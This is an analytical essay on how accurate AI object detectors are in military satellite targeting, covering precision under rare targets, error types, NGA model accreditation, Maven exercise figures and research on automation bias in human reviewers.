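An image with no detections can still be useful later. Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, describe a civilian service that searches satellite radar images for waves traveling beneath the ocean surface. Whenever the service gets a better model, it searches the entire archive again and may find waves that the old model missed. Images that never left the satellite can't be searched again this way. They might also have shown things nobody was searching for at the time. Goudemant and colleagues mention damaged buildings, which software that keeps only ships would throw away. An investigator looking into a mistaken strike might need such an image.

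If an image reaches the ground but nobody opens it, the loss is smaller than if it had been deleted, because people can go back to it later, but it still doesn't help a commander who has to decide that afternoon.

### Why most detections can be wrong

Two rates describe how well a model finds things:

recall = correct detections ÷ all real objects

precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

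When targets are rare, a model can have high recall and very low precision. In a hypothetical example, a model searches 100,000 tiles, 100 of which hold a launcher. It marks 90 of those 100 tiles, a recall of 90 percent, and wrongly marks 1 percent of the empty tiles, or 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 marked tiles hold a launcher, so its precision is about 8 percent.

Overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here. This model gives the right answer for 99 percent of tiles, but a program that never marked anything would be right for 99.9 percent and would find no launchers. Precision also depends on how many launchers are in the region where people use the model. With 10 launchers instead of 100, the same model would make 9 correct detections and about 1,000 false ones.

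The model still saves analysts a lot of time. Looking at all 100,000 tiles for 30 seconds each would take 833 hours, while reviewing only the 1,089 detections at the same pace would take about 9. If each detection needs 3 minutes, the review would take 54 hours.

Real review times vary even more than that. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, cite an earlier search in which people reviewed about 2,100 possible missile sites in 42 minutes, or 1.2 seconds each. Such sites have a distinctive layout that an expert can probably recognize at a glance. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) reports that analysts needed an average of about 10 minutes to reject a false alarm in satellite data on gas leaks, excluding obvious mistakes, because they had to study the infrastructure below and check earlier images. Deciding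 whether a truck is a launcher could be closer to either case, depending on the image quality and how much else the analyst checks.

Suppose the reviewer approves 90 percent of the true detections and rejects 95 percent of the false ones. That leaves 81 correct approvals and 50 wrong ones, so 38 percent of the approved detections are still false.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real targets. Suppose it lowers recall to 70 percent and false alarms to 0.1 percent of empty tiles.

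| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers marked, out of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| False detections | 999 | 100 |
| Precision | 8% | 41% |
| Review at 30 seconds each | 9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Review at 3 minutes each | 54 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Right approvals | 81 | 63 |
| Wrong approvals | 50 | 5 |

The stricter threshold removes nine-tenths of the wrong approvals but misses 18 more launchers. If an approval only leads to another satellite image, the original threshold may be better, since a mistake wastes one image. If an approval goes to someone choosing a weapon, 50 wrong approvals are far too many. The same model may therefore need different thresholds for different uses, and a detection that passed only the looser one shouldn't go straight to the people planning strikes.

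Results from real searches closely resemble the invented ones. Cannaday and colleagues searched satellite images of about 90,000 square kilometers of southeastern China, an area with 16 known missile sites. Their model had averaged 99.4 percent accuracy in preliminary tests. In the search, it found all 16 sites but also made 338 false detections, so its precision was 4.5 percent.

They then trained other models to find parts of a site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, and combined the results. One combination still found all 16 sites, with only 39 false detections. Another cut the false detections to 11 but missed a site. They also used the parts to improve the ranking of about 350 candidates. The best ranking moved the real sites from 63rd to 16th on average, which would have greatly helped an analyst with time for only the first 50. But the method depends on targets having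 recognizable parts close together, so it would not suit a single truck under trees.

Pinelo and colleagues found a similar gap in the ocean-wave service. Its model had a precision of 79 percent on a test in which half the images showed a wave. In operation, only about one image in twenty showed a wave, and precision was 19 percent. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut false alarms by 77 percent and raised precision to 46 percent, but it lowered recall from 96 to 82 percent.

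They later built a better model and tested it on images with a realistic share of waves. Even this test overestimated the model's precision, which was 93 percent in the test and 79 percent in use. Its recall in use was only 67 percent. The service can tolerate some misses because its satellite returns to the same places every 12 days, but a launcher may be gone in an hour.

Recall is also hard to measure once people stop opening unmarked images. In the invented example, 98,911 tiles have no detection, and 10 of them contain a launcher. Someone checking those tiles at random would open nearly 10,000, on average, for each missed launcher they found. A unit could use the model for months, find few missed launchers and conclude that the model had missed few.

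### Four kinds of error

Recall and precision are more informative than a single accuracy figure, but they still group different kinds of mistakes together. Models with similar overall test scores can also produce very different numbers of false alarms. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) found this, though in search-and-rescue images rather than satellite ones.

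The model can fail to mark an object that is in the image, such as a launcher half under a roof. Since no box appears, nobody has a reason to check. This error mostly harms the side using the software, but a model that misses civilian vehicles beside a target could also lead planners to underestimate how many civilians are there.

Sometimes the model detects an object but misidentifies it, labelling a fuel truck as a launcher, for example. In the ship test, one detected vessel in seven was given the wrong type, partly because the training data had few examples of most types. Of the 43 classes, the 33 least common each made up less than 1 percent of the vessels. These rare classes may well be the ones that interest a navy. Goudemant and colleagues suggest sending images of warships to the ground first, but only once classification is more reliable.

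The model can also identify an object correctly but mark it in the wrong place. Tests usually count a detection as correct if the overlap between the model's box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover. A correctly sized box for the 12-meter launcher could be 4 meters too far forward and still pass. Errors in aligning the whole image add to this, as does any distance the launcher has driven since the satellite passed. Detections are accurate enough to direct another sensor to the area, but a precision weapon needs a separately measured aim point.

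The hardest error to catch occurs when the software identifies an object correctly but people misunderstand its significance. When the GATR system searched Crimea for aircraft, it found crop dusters. The detections were correct, but anyone who took the crop dusters for military planes would have been badly mistaken. Similarly, a launcher may be a museum piece, and a building that was a barracks when an analyst last studied it may now be a school. The last problem bears on the strike in Minab.

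A model that only names objects can't tell a barracks from a school if the two look the same from above, because it has only the pixels to work from. More training images won't help, because the people labeling them can't see the difference either. Whitworth has said that telling combatants from non-combatants is "one of the hardest things we do in targeting", and Breaking Defense presents data labeling as a key to making AI do it reliably. Labels can teach a model to tell a tank from a bus, but not whether the people on the bus are combatants.

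Software that uses more than one image has more evidence of what a site is used for. Images taken over several months might show playground markings or buses arriving every morning, and phone data or a local map might settle the question. The software can then identify the site correctly, provided the extra information is current and a person or program looks for it. In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), the NGA's current director, Michelle Bredenkamp, says that AI handles volume, speed and patterns, while human experts ask, "What does this actually mean?" But a reviewer who gets 30 seconds and a small picture faces much the same limits as the model.

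### New terrain, weather and sensors

All these errors become more likely when the images differ from those the model was trained on. A detection model can learn to rely on the background as well as the object itself. If most of the launchers in its training images stood on pale sand, it may do worse with one on snow or wet asphalt.

*LEVIRDet* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. One test ran three versions of the same detector, each trained on a different collection of overhead images, on a fourth collection that none had trained on. They scored 12, 28 and 37 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. Some of the difference may come from how objects were labelled in each collection. A new model trained on a very large collection with 159 kinds of object scored 55, so more varied training helps, but detection is still harder in a new place than in a familiar one.

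A detector's average score across many places can hide the places where it does poorly. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the US Army's research laboratory, looked for these places by generating artificial overhead images with varied settings, seasons and weather. They ran three kinds of vehicle detector on the images and compared the results with those from real images. In both, the detectors repeatedly did poorly in cities and industrial areas. After the team added a few thousand real images from the weak settings to the training data, scores rose by up to 13 percent.

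Their images were mostly aerial and more detailed than the satellite images in the ship test, so the exact figures may not carry over. The pattern is still worrying, because civilians are most likely to be near a false detection when it occurs in a city.

Changing the sensor can reduce a model's accuracy more than changing the landscape does. Radar records how surfaces reflect radio waves, so a truck looks very different in a radar image than in a photograph. A model trained on one type of image will generally need retraining before it works on the other. Even a new camera with slightly different resolution changes how many pixels an object covers.

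In war, the other side also tries to make the images misleading. In 2024, SpaceNews reported Whitworth's warning that "very clever adversaries" would confound both training data and models. A good decoy launcher looks like a real one, so a model can mark it as a launcher while working as trained.

### What NGA accreditation covers

The NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists positive identification (being sure that an object is what the military thinks it is), accurate location and speed as aims for the agency's computer-vision models. The agency wants to automate the work of making detections' coordinates accurate and get more feedback from analysts into the models. According to the page, its Maven program has helped military commands with the goal of making models "meet or exceed" human performance at detecting, naming and tracking objects, but the page gives no figures.

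In 2024 the NGA began a pilot program to accredit models made inside and outside the agency. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reported that the program would cover generative AI as well as computer vision. Whitworth told reporters that good models mattered because a wrong identification could mean "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation".

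By May 2025 the NGA had accredited two models, one used in Maven and one from another part of the intelligence community. Whitworth said the agency had set criteria for a model card, a standard document that typically records what a model is for and how well it performed in tests. He invited others to apply and promised a quick process, "not like an onerous authority-to-operate", the security approval government software normally needs. A year later, SpaceNews reported that companies could have their models assessed in 90 days. Accreditation may help them win contracts, because buyers regard the models as vetted for operational use.

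That may be reading too much into it. NGA (2024) said that accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". This is useful because a competent assessor would ask, for instance, whether the test contained as few launchers as a real search would, and could catch the mistake that made the ocean-wave model look four times as precise as it was.

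But the NGA's definition doesn't guarantee a minimum recall or precision in a particular country or season. A 90-day assessment can cover other seasons only through archived images. Accreditation can't determine in advance which threshold a unit will choose or how long its reviewers will spend on each detection. It also can't establish that a correctly marked building is a lawful target.

Whitworth went further in his 2025 speech, describing accreditation as assurance that models will "operate with integrity and precision". He said nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, then said the best way to judge the year's progress was "to measure how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models produce detections. That measure does not cover accuracy, so a model could improve on it by producing the same false alarms sooner.

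Models also change after approval. Whitworth described a system called GAMBLER that lets troops in the field train a new model for drone images within hours or days, which used to take months. This could help a great deal in unfamiliar terrain, since troops can train the model on images of what is in front of them. But a unit may then be using a model much newer than any 90-day assessment, and it is unclear whether a retrained version of an accredited model has to be accredited again.

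## What military exercises and tests report about speed and accuracy

A detection model is only one part of a targeting team, and the US Army has tested whole teams in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. The 18th Airborne Corps, which the Army sends early to sudden crises, used the series to develop the Maven Smart System.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that soldiers in these exercises look for possible targets, identify and locate them, narrow them down to those they may lawfully attack, rank them, and assign them to units that fire. They start with simulations and work up to firing live ammunition at practice targets. The software gives artillery staff satellite images that they could not easily get before.

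Engineers work beside the soldiers and change the software in 90-day cycles. This helps improve it, but a score from one exercise may be for a version that has been replaced by the next. The program also hired the company MORSE to test the software continuously. MORSE's test results would probably be more useful to outsiders than most of what officials have said in speeches, but Probasco left out operational details because the military was still using the system.

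### A test that scored accuracy

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI* reports figures that Col. Joe O'Callaghan, who led the XVIII Airborne Corps's work on AI-enabled targeting, gave in October 2021. In a recent test, the AI alone reached 44 percent precision and people alone reached about 85 percent. When the AI showed people where to look, they exceeded 95 percent, and the work took about 60 minutes instead of more than 320.

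On these figures, the team became faster, and its error rate fell from about 15 percent to under 5. Most of the accuracy came from the human reviewers, though. Only 44 of every 100 marks the AI made were correct, so to reach 95 percent precision while keeping all 44, reviewers had to reject all but two of the 56 wrong ones. The AI mainly reduced how much searching they had to do. O'Callaghan said an analyst no longer had to look over 700 square kilometers.

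People who search only where the AI points can also miss more targets, even if their precision rises. In an area with 100 tanks, for example, people who search everywhere might find 80 and make 14 false marks, a precision of 85 percent. If the AI marks only 70 of the tanks, people who check only its marks might confirm those 70 and accept 3 false marks. Their precision would be 96 percent, but they would find ten fewer tanks. O'Callaghan described the 95 percent as "our capabilities to identify what to look for", which could mean either precision or recall (the share of targets found).

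The size of the test also matters. If it had 20 targets, 85 percent would be 17 right answers and 95 percent would be 19, so the whole improvement would come from two targets. The comparison would also be weaker if the same analysts searched the same images twice, because they would remember some of the answers. In the published remarks, O'Callaghan does not give the number of targets or say whether the same analysts searched the same images twice.

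### Twenty people and two thousand

In the best-known claim about Scarlet Dragon, Probasco writes that the corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people regard as the most efficient in US military history. That cell had more than 2,000 people, and the corps had about 20. If their output really was the same, the corps produced roughly 100 times as much per person.

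Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. They wanted to learn how the military had managed to build the system, not to audit its performance. They did not define "match", which could mean handling as many targets in a day, taking as little time per target, or both.

Efficiency was probably the main measure of success. Gen. Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps before he took over Central Command, judged the project's progress by the efficiency of targeting. Wrong targets should be fairly easy to count in an exercise, because the organizers know what is at each location. If anyone counted them, accounts of the staffing claim do not give the number.

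The two headcounts may also cover different jobs. At least 21 software and AI companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped develop the system, and some of their engineers sat with the soldiers during exercises. Other people labeled the training images and built the models. If the 2,000 in Iraq included the staff who gathered and sorted the intelligence, a fair modern count should include at least some of these people. The reduction in staff could still be very large, but it might not be a hundredfold.

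Others have since repeated the claim. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reported that Whitworth told an industry conference in May 2025, in wording close to Probasco's, that the corps had recently managed to "match and even exceed" the 2003 cell. In 2026 CSIS quoted Probasco and called the comparison the most striking public measure of the platform's productivity. These accounts all appear to repeat one finding, and only Whitworth's "even exceed" adds anything to it.

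### From 100 targets a day to 5,000

The journalist Katrina Manson says the Maven Smart System could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026). An anonymous NGA official had told her for her book, *Project Maven*, that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Dividing 1,000 by that tenfold gain gives about 100 targets a day before computer vision.

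These figures look like estimates of capacity rather than test results. "Process" could mean anything from putting a possible target on the map to taking it through legal review. The language models don't find launchers in images, so their fivefold gain presumably comes from the reading, summarizing and paperwork that follow a detection.

Actual counts are lower or harder to interpret. In 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps gave Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports 70 such targets on some days and 267 on the busiest. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, but staff may have prepared many of those long before, so the count doesn't show how many the software handled that day.

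At a capacity of 5,000 targets a day, a cell with 20 people on duty around the clock would have just under six minutes of one person's time for each target. Army leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and the ones they dismiss. A cell of 20 would then have 72 seconds of one person's time per decision.

Counting dismissals is sensible because it gives staff credit for rejections. Many dismissals would be quick, since anyone can reject an empty field at a glance. But an average of 72 seconds per decision allows a long, careful look at a doubtful building only if most other decisions take much less time.

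### Faster at which step?

Officials have also reported time savings for single steps, and these are easier to interpret. Whitworth said in 2025 that a simpler interface had cut the time to create a satellite collection request from 60 minutes to five in two 2024 exercises. This reduces staff work but doesn't shorten the wait for a satellite to pass overhead.

Whitworth also reported that the models' delay in producing detections had fallen by 80 percent in a year. In another exercise, he said, one unit's time from sensing a target to engaging it fell from hours to minutes. This is the most impressive of the three figures because it covers much more of the targeting cycle, but he did not name the unit or give the exact times. The drop could have been, for example, from two hours to 50 minutes or from nine hours to three minutes.

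Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that computer vision helped analysts sort through 40 percent more imagery in a year. This figure measures volume, not accuracy. If analysts made mistakes at the same rate as before, they made 40 percent more of them. They may also have found 40 percent more real targets, or hardly any more if the extra images mostly showed empty land.

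Company demonstrations tend to have the same gap. In one, software classified nearly 4,000 vessels in under eight minutes, or about eight a second, which no analyst could do. But the speed figure doesn't show how many vessels the software mislabeled or missed, or how long the images took to arrive. At the one-in-seven error rate of Goudemant and colleagues' ship model, about 570 of the 4,000 labels would be wrong. The company's software may do far better, and an error count would let buyers check.

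In its 2025 DASH experiments, the US Air Force measured how long software and human teams took to propose courses of action, how many options they proposed and what share were workable. All three measures are necessary. A program that offers 100 plans in ten seconds is little help to a commander if 60 of them would fail and nobody knows which. But the experiments were about planning, so they didn't test whether a model can recognize a launcher in a satellite image.

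### Snow, sand and sea spray

Reports conflict about Maven's early accuracy on drone video. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy a week into its first combat trials. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that more than half of its early detections were wrong.

Both could be true if the 80 percent was closer to recall than to precision. The difference matters to the person watching the screen. Special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. They started using it again after a contractor helped them adjust it, and during one raid it marked a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

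The most widely repeated accuracy figures come from Manson's 2024 reporting for Bloomberg. Maven was right about 60 percent of the time, and below 30 percent in bad conditions, while human analysts were right 84 percent of the time. In O'Callaghan's test three years earlier, the machine scored 44 percent and humans 85 percent. The models may have improved between the two, but this is uncertain because "right" in Manson's figures may not mean the same as "precision" in O'Callaghan's.

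The corps had people check what the machine found, and in the 2021 test that combination beat both the machine and people working alone. The 60 and 84 percent figures therefore don't show that the military replaced good analysts with a worse machine, as critics sometimes argue. The drop below 30 percent is more worrying, because a reviewer who has learned to expect six in ten of the machine's marks to be correct may be slow to notice the decline.

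The war in Ukraine shows how such a drop can happen. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the models were not ready for snow or tanks, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The US team gathered more satellite images, asked its technology suppliers for better models and retrained them overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as training material. The models then began to find things.

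This is good evidence that retraining can work fast, but weaker evidence about harder searches, because a long line of tanks on a road gives engineers many clear examples in one place. Airwars says that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, and that its accuracy can drop in deserts such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. The detectors in the civilian LEVIRDet test also did poorly on unfamiliar images, though more varied training helped.

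Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon program told Probasco's team that they too had noticed a model getting worse as the weather changed, and had worked with the developers to improve it. In some cases operators switched a model off when its accuracy fell. This is sensible, but it depends on operators noticing the errors, and missed tanks are harder to notice than false marks.

The Pentagon later tried to adapt Maven's models, which detected tanks in satellite images, to recognize Chinese warships from drones. In demonstrations, the models sometimes recognized a destroyer. But in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that spray on the lens of a drone boat could make them lose track of a ship. Engineers struggled to fit the models onto drones from different makers, some of whom thought their own software was good enough. Spray does not affect satellites, but engineers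 working on satellite imagery also had to solve new problems when they moved a working model to new conditions.

All these figures are out of date. Computer vision has improved since 2024, the military has more training images, and the NGA has begun accrediting models. The current models are probably better, perhaps much better, but nobody has published comparable scores, broken down by terrain and weather, that would show by how much. In March 2026 Manson was still calling for concrete examples of where the algorithms are and aren't reliable.

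### Can targeting get faster without losing rigor?

CSIS argues that the Maven Smart System can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because the platform lets people check the AI's labels. This feature makes careful work possible, but it doesn't show how carefully people check the labels when they are busy.

There is a good case for the modest version of the claim. Speed and accuracy both reportedly improved in the 2021 test. Software can also remove mistakes caused by handling information by hand. Manson describes a 2001 strike in Afghanistan in which a targeting device ran out of battery. When the device came back on, it had reset to its own location instead of the enemy's, and the missile hit US forces. A map that shows friendly troops beside the proposed target gives someone a chance to catch such an error. Probasco also describes the manual process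 as full of opportunities for error.

The stronger claim that the military now works much faster and still checks each target as well as before would require comparing the errors per target, the time spent on each and the number of independent sources behind it, before and after the military began using the platform. Manson told Hendrix that the public would need the military to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to confirm each target.

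In 2023 and 2024, the platform's developers counted six points in the decision cycle that involved a human. Computers were taking over at three of them, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. A person still made the final decision to strike, but would be relying on earlier steps that fewer people had examined, which gives some reason for concern.

GZERO Media relays Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who was skeptical of the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had marked each target. Quick approval is reasonable when nearly every mark is correct and obvious. But with the model from the 2021 test, someone who accepted everything would have approved more wrong marks than right ones.

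Volume also affects what "without loss of rigor" should mean. Combining the accuracy figures from 2021 with the later capacity figures gives a rough illustration.

| | Targets a day | Share correct | Wrong a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 100 | 85% | 15 |
| People with AI | 5,000 | 95% | 250 |

Decisions in the second row are more likely to be right than those in the first, but almost 17 times as many are wrong. Later checks would catch some of these errors, and commanders need not strike every target that staff propose. The military would also find far more real targets. To keep wrong targets at 15 a day while handling 5,000, the team would have to be right 99.7 percent of the time.

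### Enemies, civilians and the cost of a mistake

Accuracy is easier to measure in exercises than in war because the organizers know where every practice target is and can count hits, misses and false alarms the same day. They can also run the same scenario with and without the software, which is impossible in a real battle.

Exercises are less suited to testing how well the software handles deception. They can include decoys, but the people who build them are usually not at risk of being killed if the decoys fail. A real enemy watches which vehicles get hit and changes its camouflage, routes and radio habits in response. Software on a 90-day development cycle may get better at recognizing decoys that have already been used against it and still fail against a new kind. Exercises could test this better if a separate team had weeks to study the software and could use any method to fool it.

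Civilians are even harder to simulate. Planners can place a school in an exercise and see whether staff notice it on the no-strike list, but this only tests schools that someone already knew about. The more dangerous case is a school missing from the list. An exercise can imitate that by giving staff an outdated record, but the score then depends on whether they look for newer information, and a cell aiming for 1,000 decisions an hour has little time to do so.

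The acceptable error rate also depends on where the algorithm is used. People in the military told Manson that they would accept more risk from algorithms at sea than in a city, because a miss at sea hits water instead of civilians. The argument is reasonable if merchant ships and fishing boats have had time to leave. By the same reasoning, a good score in a naval exercise doesn't justify using the same model at the same threshold over a town.

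A single accuracy score weights all mistakes equally. Two targeting cells that each get 95 of 100 decisions right would score the same, even if one cell's five errors were strikes on empty ground and the other's were strikes on five apartment buildings. Exercise staff could penalize strikes on apartment buildings much more heavily, but they would first have to decide how many missed launchers count as much as one such strike, a trade-off commanders make in war even when no one has put a number on it.

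## Experiments on people who decide with machine advice

A human check makes a strike safer only if the person doing it notices when the software is wrong. Published results from military exercises rarely show how often people notice. Researchers have studied this more directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook something because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice from a machine.

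People can die when operators rely too heavily on an automated system or wrongly reject its output. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that caused three deaths. Failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to them, as did an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

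### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn had about 9,000 adults in nine countries decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. An adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their original answer.

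The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The instructions described it either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and its advice was randomly set to be right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants got no advice.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that novices are wary of AI, that a little knowledge makes people trust it too much, and that deeper knowledge brings their trust closer to the right level. Random advice should contradict a first answer about half the time, so a rate of 25 percent means that people changed their answers in roughly half of the disagreements.

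Changing an answer can still be reasonable. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The curve is therefore better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much. There is some evidence that knowledge of AI helps people judge when to change their answers. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that improved the answer rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

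Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. Counting only those in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8 and 18 percent.

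The figures on distrust are harder to interpret because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that people were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But 702 people who got AI advice in four of nine conditions would have seen it in about 1,560 easy rounds, close to the 1,592 counted, which suggests that rounds with agreement were not excluded. If so, someone who was already right and kept that answer was counted as rejecting good advice.

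Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helped the cadets, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets took the survey three years after the public and got 77 percent right in practice, against the public's 52 percent. Neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, so neither easily explains the gap between the two groups.

The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as well tested. In this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, though trusting a well-tested adviser more would ordinarily be sensible. Accreditation of a detection model might similarly make a reviewer more likely to defer to it on terrain that the tests didn't cover.

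A quick judgment about a partly hidden object is reasonably similar to accepting or dismissing a detection. But participants always answered before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst may see the machine's detection first. The task also couldn't test whether people overlook things the machine fails to mark, because participants were always shown the aircraft.

### Rare targets and rare mistakes

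Most satellite images contain no target, and people often miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

Experts are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 cases of breast cancer and 50 without it into a hospital's screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in everyday work than in that session.

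The low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers received feedback increased detection of rare targets, but they also increased false alarms. More recently, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* has proposed another remedy, and the study of motivation and false feedback found that both reduced the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and traced most misses to drifting attention. If that holds for analysts, shorter shifts may help more than instructions to look harder.

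Triage software changes how often reviewers see targets. In the hypothetical search described earlier, one tile in 1,000 held a launcher, compared with one in 12 of the tiles the model marked. A reviewer who looks only at marked tiles sees launchers far more often and should be less likely to overlook them. Launchers are rarer among the unmarked tiles than in the full set, so they are harder for an analyst to catch in spot checks.

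Better models can make human review less effective, because reviewers are more likely to overlook errors when errors are rare. Suppose half of a model's 1,000 marks are wrong and reviewers overlook 7 percent of the wrong ones. Then 35 errors get through. If a better model makes only 10 wrong marks but reviewers overlook 30 percent of them, 3 get through. The better model is still much safer, but reviewers catch 70 percent of its errors instead of 93 percent.

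These miss rates come from a different task, so they only illustrate the problem. But they are consistent with a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied.

### Trained searchers and machine marks

The closest published match to an image analyst's job may be a US Navy experiment with sonar. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 active-duty personnel trained to look for threats on the seabed. The personnel searched long sonar images into which the researchers had inserted ten targets. In some sessions, software drew dashed circles around possible targets, and the searchers clicked to accept or reject each one. The software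 missed some targets and marked some harmless objects, at rates similar to those of systems in service.

The machine's circles made almost no difference to how many targets people found. Rested searchers found 79.4 percent of the targets with the circles and 78.7 percent without them. They accepted about 27 percent of the wrong circles they saw and rejected about 22 percent of the right ones, so the same group sometimes trusted the machine too much and sometimes too little. The circles didn't clearly save time either.

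The circles may have helped people find marked targets while making them less careful elsewhere, which could leave the average unchanged. Smith and colleagues warn that searchers may stop after finding a marked target, or assume that the software has marked everything. Breast screening uses similar marks to keep readers from missing rare cancers, as *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* explains. *The message matters* found that changing how the computer's recommendation was presented affected cancer detection. In a simpler task with shapes, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that correct cues made people faster and more accurate. The gap between correct and wrong cues was largest when the task was difficult, as it presumably is with blurry images of camouflaged vehicles.

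The sonar searchers also worked through the night. After 24 hours awake, they still found 78 percent of targets with the circles, but they had become more confident in their false alarms. Smith and colleagues suggest that the searchers stayed accurate but became worse at judging their own accuracy. Every night session included the circles, so the experiment can't show whether the software protected people from fatigue or they would have done as well without it.

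These results are more relevant than most because the searchers had formal training and used a realistic interface. But each worked alone and had up to three hours per session, much more time than a busy targeting cell would give its reviewers.

### Less time, higher stakes

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested time pressure on 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an estimate from a working detection model. For half of the images they had a 10-second countdown.

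The model's estimates of the percentage of tumor cells in an image improved the experts' average accuracy, with and without a countdown. The advice helped less on the yes-or-no question of whether an image reached 25 percent, the minimum for one medical test. On that question, the experts switched their answer to agree with the model 67 times out of 560, correcting a mistake 29 times and abandoning a right answer 38 times.

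Wrong advice overturned a right answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, or about 7 percent of the time. In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but with so few cases this difference is only suggestive. The experts also gave the model's advice more weight when they were short of time.

More experienced pathologists relied on the model less, which supports assigning difficult images to senior analysts. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed countdown is unlike clinical work, where pressure usually comes from the number of cases. Targeting cells face the same kind of pressure, since a reviewer may have no time limit on any one image but know that 400 others are waiting.

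When people see the advice also matters. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes earlier experiments in which people under time pressure tended to stick with whichever answer came first, their own or the machine's. When they saw the machine's answer first, they responded faster with similar accuracy. A commander who wants speed therefore has a good reason to show analysts the boxes immediately, but analysts are also least likely to reject a wrong box when they see it first. One compromise would be to hide the boxes on images of towns until the analyst has made a first judgment.

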